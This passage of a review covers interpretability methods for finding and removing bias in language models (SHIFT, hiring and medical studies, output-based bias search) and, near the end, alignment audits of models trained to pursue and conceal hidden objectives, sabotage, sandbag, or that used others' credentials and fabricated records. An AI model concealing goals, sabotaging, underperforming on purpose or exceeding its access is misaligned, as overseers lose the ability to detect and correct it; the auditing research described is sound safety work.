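The procedure, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts by finding the features that the classifier depends on. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for the attention, MLP and residual stream activations of each layer. They rewrote each activation vector x as

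x = sum of fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ its direction, b a constant and ε whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because they kept ε, the rewritten model gives exactly the same answers as the original. The drawback is that nobody can read what ε contains.

They then scored each feature by how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would grow without it:

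effect of fᵢ = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x), where m = −log P(correct label)

For example, if removing a feature lowered the probability of the correct label from 90% to 60%, its effect would be ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with integrated gradients, using ten steps. They added up each feature's effects over all tokens, averaged the totals over biographies and kept the features above a threshold. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

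A person then had to decide which of these features were related to being a professor or a nurse. The researchers looked up each one on Neuronpedia, a website that displays the texts on which a feature is most active and the words it makes more likely. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 irrelevant to the profession. They could therefore tell that most of what the classifier relied on had nothing to do with the task, without using any labeled examples of male nurses or female professors.

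### What removing them did

The researchers set the rejected features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with those features still at zero. The table gives results on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Version | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
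|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
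| Neurons chosen with balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After the features were removed and the classifiers retrained, both predicted professions as accurately as classifiers trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which features were removed.

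In Gemma, removing features ended the classifier's dependence on gender but left its accuracy at 76.0%, which isn't surprising, since the researchers had switched off all but three of the features it relied on most. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.0%. Retraining could also have brought the bias back, because gender still predicted every training label, but the classifier's agreement with gender barely changed. With the main gender features gone, words about the profession were apparently an easier cue than gender.

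Selecting features by human judgement worked about as well as an automatic method that used the answers. For this comparison, Marks and colleagues removed the features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Accuracy was the same as with human selection in Pythia and about five points higher in Gemma.

### Neurons in place of features

The researchers also tried the procedure on neurons, meaning single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention or MLP output. They gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers, so they could not tell whether it was used for gender or profession. In a separate survey on Pythia, volunteers rated how interpretable each unit was from 0 to 100. The neurons most influential on this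 task averaged 36.0, and the features averaged 81.5. The volunteers were machine learning researchers, so other readers might find both harder to interpret.

Instead, the researchers used the balanced set to choose which neurons to remove, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. The human judges did not have this advantage, but their choices still worked much better. In Gemma, removing the neurons made the classifier depend slightly more on gender, and accuracy for the worst group fell to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict the profession.

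Removing 55 neurons is a much smaller intervention than removing 55 features, though. In the paper's experiments on grammar, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma, the figures were 500 and 50,000. The study doesn't report what happens after removing several hundred neurons. It does show that a person could do the judging with features but not with neurons, at least with the tools of the time.

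### Same answers, different reasons

Marks describes the general problem in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in D. One may rely on profession and the other on gender, but comparing their outputs on D cannot distinguish them, however large D is.

This makes the experiment the clearest case so far of using a model's internals to find a bias that its test set hides. A different set of prompts was enough to reveal the biases in Llama 3 and Qwen3, but no measurement of this classifier's outputs on the available data could have revealed its use of gender. The balanced set also provided an independent check. On it, the classifier failed on female professors and male nurses, as the features had suggested it would, and removing the features fixed most of the failures. Marks argues in *Downstream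 applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is evidence that an insight about a model is real.

The keyword classifier weakens the claim that nobody else could have solved this problem. It compares each biography with 20 words, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and predicts the profession from the 20 similarities. Someone who knows what nurses and professors do can build it without inspecting any features. In Gemma it reached 90.2%, far above the 76.0% from removing features without retraining and about five points below the final result. But it replaces the biased classifier without revealing that the original used gender.

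A commenter on Marks's post also objected that the text used to train the autoencoders and label their features came from a large general collection, which must include some male nurses and female professors. The judges may therefore have had indirect help from cases the experiment was supposed to withhold. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would have been enough to label most features, since anyone can notice that a feature is active only on female pronouns. He conceded that the biographies couldn't rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but called that hypothesis "a bit crazy". A similar hypothesis would be more plausible for a subtler cue in a larger model.

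### An easy case

The researchers deliberately made gender match profession perfectly in the training data, which is rare in real data. When the match is only partial, a classifier may rely far less on gender. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* had to flip a quarter of the training labels because profession words otherwise predicted the labels too well for the classifier to rely on gender. For Gemma, Marks and colleagues also chose the layer whose classifier generalised worst to the balanced set. Many other layers did equally well on the training distribution, so a developer who chose one of those might have started with a less biased classifier. They disclose that this was the only choice they made using the balanced set, and say they wanted the most room for improvement.

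The people who judged the features also knew which unintended cue they were looking for. The paper presents SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the cue in advance, but it doesn't report a trial with judges who didn't know it. Such judges would probably have spotted the cue in this task anyway, since most of the features concerned pronouns, names or other gendered words. Marks calls reading the features trivial here and expects it to fail completely in harder cases. For example, if a classifier had one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans", the texts that activate them might look the same.

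A balanced test set would have exposed the bias without any of this work, and Bias in Bios contains the biographies to build one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests only on people whose gender is less common in their profession, so relying on gender misleads a classifier every time. Even without such biographies, a developer who suspected that the classifier used gender could have changed the names and pronouns in the training texts and checked whether its answers changed.

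In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks expects ordinary training methods to fix a problem better than interpretability would if the problem shows in a model's outputs, and he recommends trying to get better data first. He sees a use for inspecting a model's internals when that data is hard to get. For example, all the X-rays showing pneumonia might come from one hospital and all the others from a second, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Getting a balanced set might then require moving sick patients between hospitals.

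### Larger models and natural shortcuts

Much of the later work turned the experiment into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model or with a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue. *SAEBench* (2025) made this a standard test called Spurious Correlation Removal, using Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the score as

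(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original experiment without retraining would score 0.86 for Pythia, from (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), but only 0.30 for Gemma. Researchers still run the test mostly on small models. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

Automating the experiment removed its most important test for finding hidden bias, which was whether anyone could discover a concept they didn't already know to look for. Training a probe to find gender features requires knowing that gender is the problem and having labels for it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) likewise chose features by their effect on the balanced set. These versions measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates two known concepts.

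*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to Gemma-2-9B, keeping the human judge and the planted confound.

| Gemma-2-9B | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| Keyword classifier | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
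| Trained on balanced set | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

The method works on a model more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, but its advantage over 20 keywords has shrunk to 1.3 points. That is too small to mean much, because training on balanced data, the supposed upper limit, scores below the retrained classifier. Yin and colleagues also found candidate features with a sparse linear regression, which uses only correlations. The regression took 107 seconds instead of 908 and reached 96.9% after retraining. For this task, they could find the right features without estimating causal effects, but they still had to remove the features to confirm that they mattered.

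*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid using a judge and reports better results than earlier methods on "real-world fine-tuning tasks". GPT-4o wrote at least one of its datasets, a collection of medical texts.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. The researchers were using Gemma-2-9B to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature ranked a random ChatGPT text above a random human one 82% of the time, yet it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This shortcut would have raised scores on a test set drawn from the same collection.

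Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the punctuation cue without an autoencoder. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it too was most active on punctuation. Both methods use the model's internals, but the classifier doesn't need a dictionary of features. They think one possible advantage of the autoencoder is that it can separate several independent cues, whereas a single classifier blends them.

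The researchers also tested whether discarding suspicious features helps when the inputs change. A language model ranked eight features for each of three tasks by relevance, and the researchers kept only the highest-ranked ones. Performance on the changed inputs improved slightly on two tasks, while the paper's account of the third contradicts itself. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by changing the inputs. In one task, the best feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to its French translation. A person judging that feature would have kept it, since it was exactly relevant to the task.

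## Hiring and medical decisions under realistic prompts

Employers already use language models to screen job applications. Whereas Marks and colleagues built their biography classifier to learn a shortcut, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that pass a simple hiring test stay fair when the prompt resembles a real vacancy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they report that most did not, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Editing the open models' activations removed most of the bias.

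### The same CV under different names

Karvonen and Marks varied only the name and pronouns in the CVs of information technology workers, so that the candidate appeared to be a Black or white man or woman. The model decided whether to interview each candidate. Most runs used four versions of each of 111 CVs, which gives 222 applications for each race and each gender.

Every prompt contains one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminds the model that discrimination is illegal. The others forbid positive as well as negative discrimination, ask the model to check for hidden assumptions, or set out principles of fair hiring at length. The simple prompts follow the design of earlier studies, which found such instructions sufficient. The realistic prompts add a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, usually with a location. Some also say that more than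 200 people have applied for 10 interviews and that only the top 10% should get one.

The table compares simple prompts with prompts that describe Meta. In both cases, the model answers only "yes" or "no". The race gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, and the gender gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. Both gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

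| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

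With the shortest instruction, Mistral selected 44.1% of the candidates with Black names for interview, compared with 29.7% of those with white names and identical CVs. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points on simple prompts, making it an exception to the claim that such prompts show almost no bias.

All the average gaps on the realistic prompts favour Black candidates and women. Human employers in a 2004 field experiment, by contrast, called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often. The gaps persisted even when the models were told not to favour disadvantaged groups, and Gemini's race gap was then 10.8 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but they stayed about the same when it was deleted from the prompts. The published results include no runs without an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell whether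 these instructions contribute to the gaps.

The gap grew partly because the models accepted fewer candidates. Mistral accepted about 87% of applicants on the simple prompts, which left little room for a gap, but only about 40% with the Meta text. On the simple prompts, the odds of an interview were 1.19 times as high for Black candidates as for white ones. If that ratio had stayed the same, the gap with the Meta text would have been about 4 points. It was 11.6 points, so the realistic prompt also strengthened the preference for Black candidates.

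Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer narrowed the race gaps. Telling the models to be highly selective widened them again, to about 7 points in Gemini and 8 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in these runs. GPT-4o's gap changed much less, from 3.8 points to 4.6. A developer who tested only one of these prompts could easily have misjudged the gaps under the others.

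### Reasons that leave out race and gender

In settings where the decisions were clearly biased, the written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked this by searching the reasons for relevant terms and having GPT-4o review them. They also found no mention in Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on the 63 CVs for which changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision.

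In one pair, Claude read the same CV from a military IT specialist under two names. It recommended an interview for Tamika Williams because of her 20 years of experience, her engineering degree and her leadership. It rejected Todd Baker, citing an outdated CV format and too little experience at modern technology companies. It had noted similar weaknesses in Williams's application but decided her strengths outweighed them.

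Removing names from the CVs does not solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous CVs and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. A college may also signal prestige or academic focus, so this comparison alone can't prove that the models responded to race.

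### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in the activations that track race and gender. They ran the four open models on a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios from an earlier study, which contained no real CVs. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for the two groups, such as white and Black, to get r₁ and r₂. The direction is

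d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + ε), u = d / ‖d‖

where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ keeps a few coordinates with very large values from dominating the result. The midpoint between the two groups along this direction is

b = ½ × (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

and the edit moves every activation v to it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the group averages along the race direction are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. A token at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and a token at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Both end up at 2, so the next layer receives the same value for both along this direction. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and in every layer. Setting the values along these directions to zero instead worked in two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

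The next table gives the results with the Meta text. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Race gap after | Gender gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
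| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |

The race gap nearly disappeared in all four models. The edit also reduced the average gap between colleges to about 2 points or less, although the researchers had found the directions using names and explicit descriptions. This is good evidence that the college names affected decisions partly through race.

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is always below 2.5%, but this applies only to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The average size of its gender gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. For race in Mistral, the same calculation gives a drop from 11.6 to 1.9 points, so that improvement is real.

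The edit can also change how strict a model is. The researchers attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. But in Gemma-3 12B, the interview rate after the edit was 67%, well above the original rates for both white (48%) and Black (59%) candidates, and equalizing the two groups doesn't require accepting more of both. The paper doesn't report a control that moves activations along random directions, which would show how much of this change comes from disturbing the activations in general.

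This study revealed the bias by changing the name on a CV under realistic prompts, not through interpretability. The internal analysis provided a way to reduce the bias where instructions had failed. It didn't identify the neurons or attention heads through which a name affects the decision, because the edit acts on whole activation vectors throughout the network.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict the bias from the models' internal features. Using attribution patching and sparse autoencoders on simple prompts, they found that models with more influential race and gender features tended to be more biased on realistic prompts. They draw no firm conclusion because they had few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and got inconsistent results when trying to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

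### Where a medical model represents gender and race

The hiring edit changed every layer, so it gives little evidence of where a model represents gender or race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) investigated this in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They prompted it to write short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. Women made up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 64% and 76% in US studies.

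Using activation patching, the researchers pasted an MLP block's output at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" into the prompt for a new patient, at one token and in the same layer. They measured

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the change and p* the probability after it. An increase from 10% to 55%, for example, would score 0.5. The effect was concentrated in layer 18, near the middle of the model, at the last token of the disease's name. Pasting the output unchanged was not enough to change the patient's gender in the generated descriptions, but doubling it made every patient male. The output for "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect when scaled up. It also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about occupations, which came from the prompts that Vig and colleagues had used on GPT-2.

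Narrowing gender down to one MLP block still leaves thousands of neurons. As with the neurons that steered investment advice, the model may not depend on this block when nobody intervenes.

Race was more spread out across the model, with changes in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 both affecting it. Changing several neighbouring layers at once often worked better than changing one. The results also depended on the target race. For hepatitis B, 74% of the invented patients were Asian before any change. A change in layer 4 made 98% of the patients Hispanic, while the same change in layer 19 made only 1% Hispanic. No setting made more than 61% of them white.

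Ahsan and colleagues then used the method on 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, after removing references to gender. Setting the patient's gender to female instead of male raised the share the model considered at risk of depression by 3.5 percentage points. Setting race to Black instead of white raised it by 8.3 points, though this effect varied widely between prompts. Stating the gender in the prompt gave a difference of 3.6 points and stating the race gave 4.3, so an ordinary test would have found both effects. The effects may also reflect population statistics, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults.

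The effect on diagnosis was smaller. The model ranked possible diagnoses for two teaching cases, one for gender and one for race. Changing the patient's gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places, and changing the patient's race moved it by 0.08. Both differences were statistically significant, but with only one case for each, it is unclear whether they would recur with other patients.

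### From invented patients to hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a hospital patient was Black or white from the autoencoder features active on the patient's discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African-American", but also to imprisonment, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

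The standard public labels for the model's features were often misleading in medical text. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements. An auditor relying on these labels could easily have dismissed a relevant feature, so the researchers had another language model write new ones based on clinical notes.

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the race feature affects decisions by strengthening it while each model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models named the patient's race when asked, but it never appeared in their reasoning.

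The researchers describe strengthening a feature as changing only the patient's race, but their findings contradict this. If the feature also responds to imprisonment and gunshot wounds, strengthening it could suggest violence directly. The comparison with white patients doesn't rule this out, because it used features from different layers. Adding only the patient's race to the same notes would be a cleaner test.

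Switching the race feature off worked fairly well for invented patients:

| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients | With anti-bias instruction | With race feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It barely worked on more realistic tasks. The researchers added "African-American" or "white" to hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked both models whether to give pain medication to patients who should receive it. They measured bias as

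Δ = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no" for the Black patient) − (the same difference for the white patient)

The gaps before any intervention ranged from −0.20 to 0.51. A gap of 0.51 means the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black patient. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

Switching off all the race-related features (seven in one model, nine in the other) reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. It had no effect on the other three tasks, and extending the change to five layers did not help. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth task, which concerned cocaine, the model overcorrected and leaned towards "yes" for white patients.

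This is the opposite of the hiring result, where instructions failed and an internal edit worked, but the edits were very different. Karvonen and Marks calculated a direction from the difference between two groups and applied it in every layer. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features whose descriptions mentioned race, in at most five layers. They suggest that race may be more dispersed in realistic tasks and mixed with clinical concepts, in which case removing a few labelled features would leave much of it in place. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so testing both edits on the same notes would be the best way to find out which difference mattered.

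### Searching for unstated biases from outputs alone

All of these studies began with race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. The search uses only the model's answers, and researchers don't have to specify a bias in advance.

A language model first reads 30 of the applications and proposes characteristics that might affect the decision, such as writing style or religion. A second model writes two versions of many applications, one with the characteristic and one without it. The model under test decides on both. Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. If n₁ candidates succeed only with the characteristic and n₂ only without it, out of n pairs, then

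effect = (n₁ − n₂) / n

and McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

For example, if 80 of 1,000 candidates succeed only with the characteristic and 40 only without it, the effect is 4 percentage points and χ² is 13.3, with a p-value of about 0.0003. When the search tests 50 characteristics, it requires a p-value below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, so this one would pass. Another model then checks the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. If more than 30% of the responses cite the characteristic as a reason, the search discards it.

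Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using Karvonen and Marks's dataset for hiring. Their search again found gender and race biases, without being told to look for them. Every unstated gender bias in the three tasks favoured women, and every unstated racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The search also found preferences that Karvonen and Marks hadn't considered. QwQ-32B was 4.0 percentage points more likely to interview candidates who knew Spanish, and Gemma 3 27B was 4.4 percentage points more likely to approve loan applications written in formal language.

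In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible and suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. Across 1,490 pairs, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approval by 6.0 points, and only 1.7% of the relevant responses cited ethnicity as a reason.

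To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or reject certain characteristics. The search detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and always got the direction right. It also correctly discarded all 40 biases that the model stated openly.

The 52 biases it found in ordinary models average 3.4 points. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds because the strict statistics exclude borderline cases. Excluding those cases makes the list of biases incomplete, but it doesn't make the reported effects too small. Keeping only significant results and ending a test early when the evidence looks strong tend to make the remaining estimates too large.

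Some of the findings may also reflect legitimate preferences. When fluency in Spanish was added to one CV, so was a line about translating documents, which is extra work experience. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics because the two versions differed in other ways, but some flawed pairs probably remained. The researchers treat each result as a candidate for further investigation, not as proof of discrimination.

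### What each approach can find, and at what cost

The search from outputs works on commercial models whose developers don't release the weights, including GPT-4.1 and Claude. Its main drawback is the number of responses it needs. Testing one characteristic on all 1,336 hiring applications takes 2,672 responses, and the researchers typically tested 30 to 190 characteristics per model. Running all those tests in full would take between about 80,000 and 508,000 responses, plus those needed to write and check the applications. Stopping tests early reduces the number of test responses by roughly a third.

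The search can find only biases that the first model lists as candidates and that affect decisions on the applications it tests. If it used only the simple prompts from the hiring study, it might miss the race gap. The search also leaves the tested model unchanged, so a developer still needs a way to reduce any bias it finds.

The hiring edit requires the model's weights and examples of the two groups, so someone has to suspect the bias first. Once they have the direction from those examples, they can apply the edit to every new application without writing more prompts. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find possible associations they weren't looking for, such as the one between race and imprisonment, but they need an autoencoder trained for that model.

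An auditor can also combine the two approaches. Arcuschin and colleagues' search accepts characteristics that people propose, so the auditor could add associations found in a model's features and test whether they change its decisions. If they do, the same pairs of applications could be used as examples for an internal edit, and new pairs could test whether the edit worked.

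## Concealed objectives and models that recognise a test

Arcuschin and colleagues start their search from a list of candidate biases. An objective that a model acquired by accident may not be on any such list, and further training may have taught the model to deny it. A model may also behave well only when a prompt looks like a test, which would make its test results misleading. Developers have started to look inside their models for signs of both problems. Most of the evidence concerns directions in the activations and features from sparse autoencoders, and hardly any concerns single neurons or attention heads.

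### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. During training, an automatic judge often scores a language model's answers, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. If the judge scored bulleted lists too highly, for example, the model would learn to add lists whether or not they helped. Marks and Treutlein's team trained a model to exploit known biases of such a judge, then trained it to conceal that objective. A benchmark scored by the same judge would have counted the exploits as good answers.

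*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its concealed objective. This shows that an audit can uncover such an objective, but not which auditing tools work better, because there was only one model and the teams may have differed in skill. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, got around this by giving the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, it used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model and examining its answers.

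An audit has to include some normal models, because an auditor who suspected every model would also find every hidden objective. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two normal models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the normal models. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence about models that hide what they are doing.

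### Comparing auditing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare the tools more systematically. Each is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 chats that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not disclose the behaviour, while the stricter one also penalised answers that did.

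An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
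| Continuing plain text, many prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, many prompts | no | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only outputs. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

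Five of the tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the "logit lens" (which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions) and "activation oracles" (models trained to describe activations in words). After the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from chats. After the stricter training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on chat-trained ones.

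The advantage of the output-only tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% for the chat-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, so the tool may partly be recovering the training material. In the hardest group, chat-trained models with the stricter training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

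One model expressed scepticism towards regulating AI only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, after features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two output-only tools.

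None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had this model write user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The internal tools may have failed because the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles examined activations on 50 generic prompts, which might not reveal a behaviour that depends on who is asking.

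The success rates also depend on what the agent did with the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was misleading because they often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

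The comparison's results apply only partly to real audits, for two reasons. The agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model has no list of planted behaviours to check guesses against. The behaviours also came from a short, narrow round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. This should make internal tools look better than they would on a behaviour that emerged gradually, but they still did worse than the best output-only tools.

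Outputs may not always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which teams without access to the models' internals failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. OpenAI's auditing agents, however, have found problems that nobody planted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. Problems like these are visible in what a model does, so an auditor can find them without examining activations.

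### When the model recognises the benchmark

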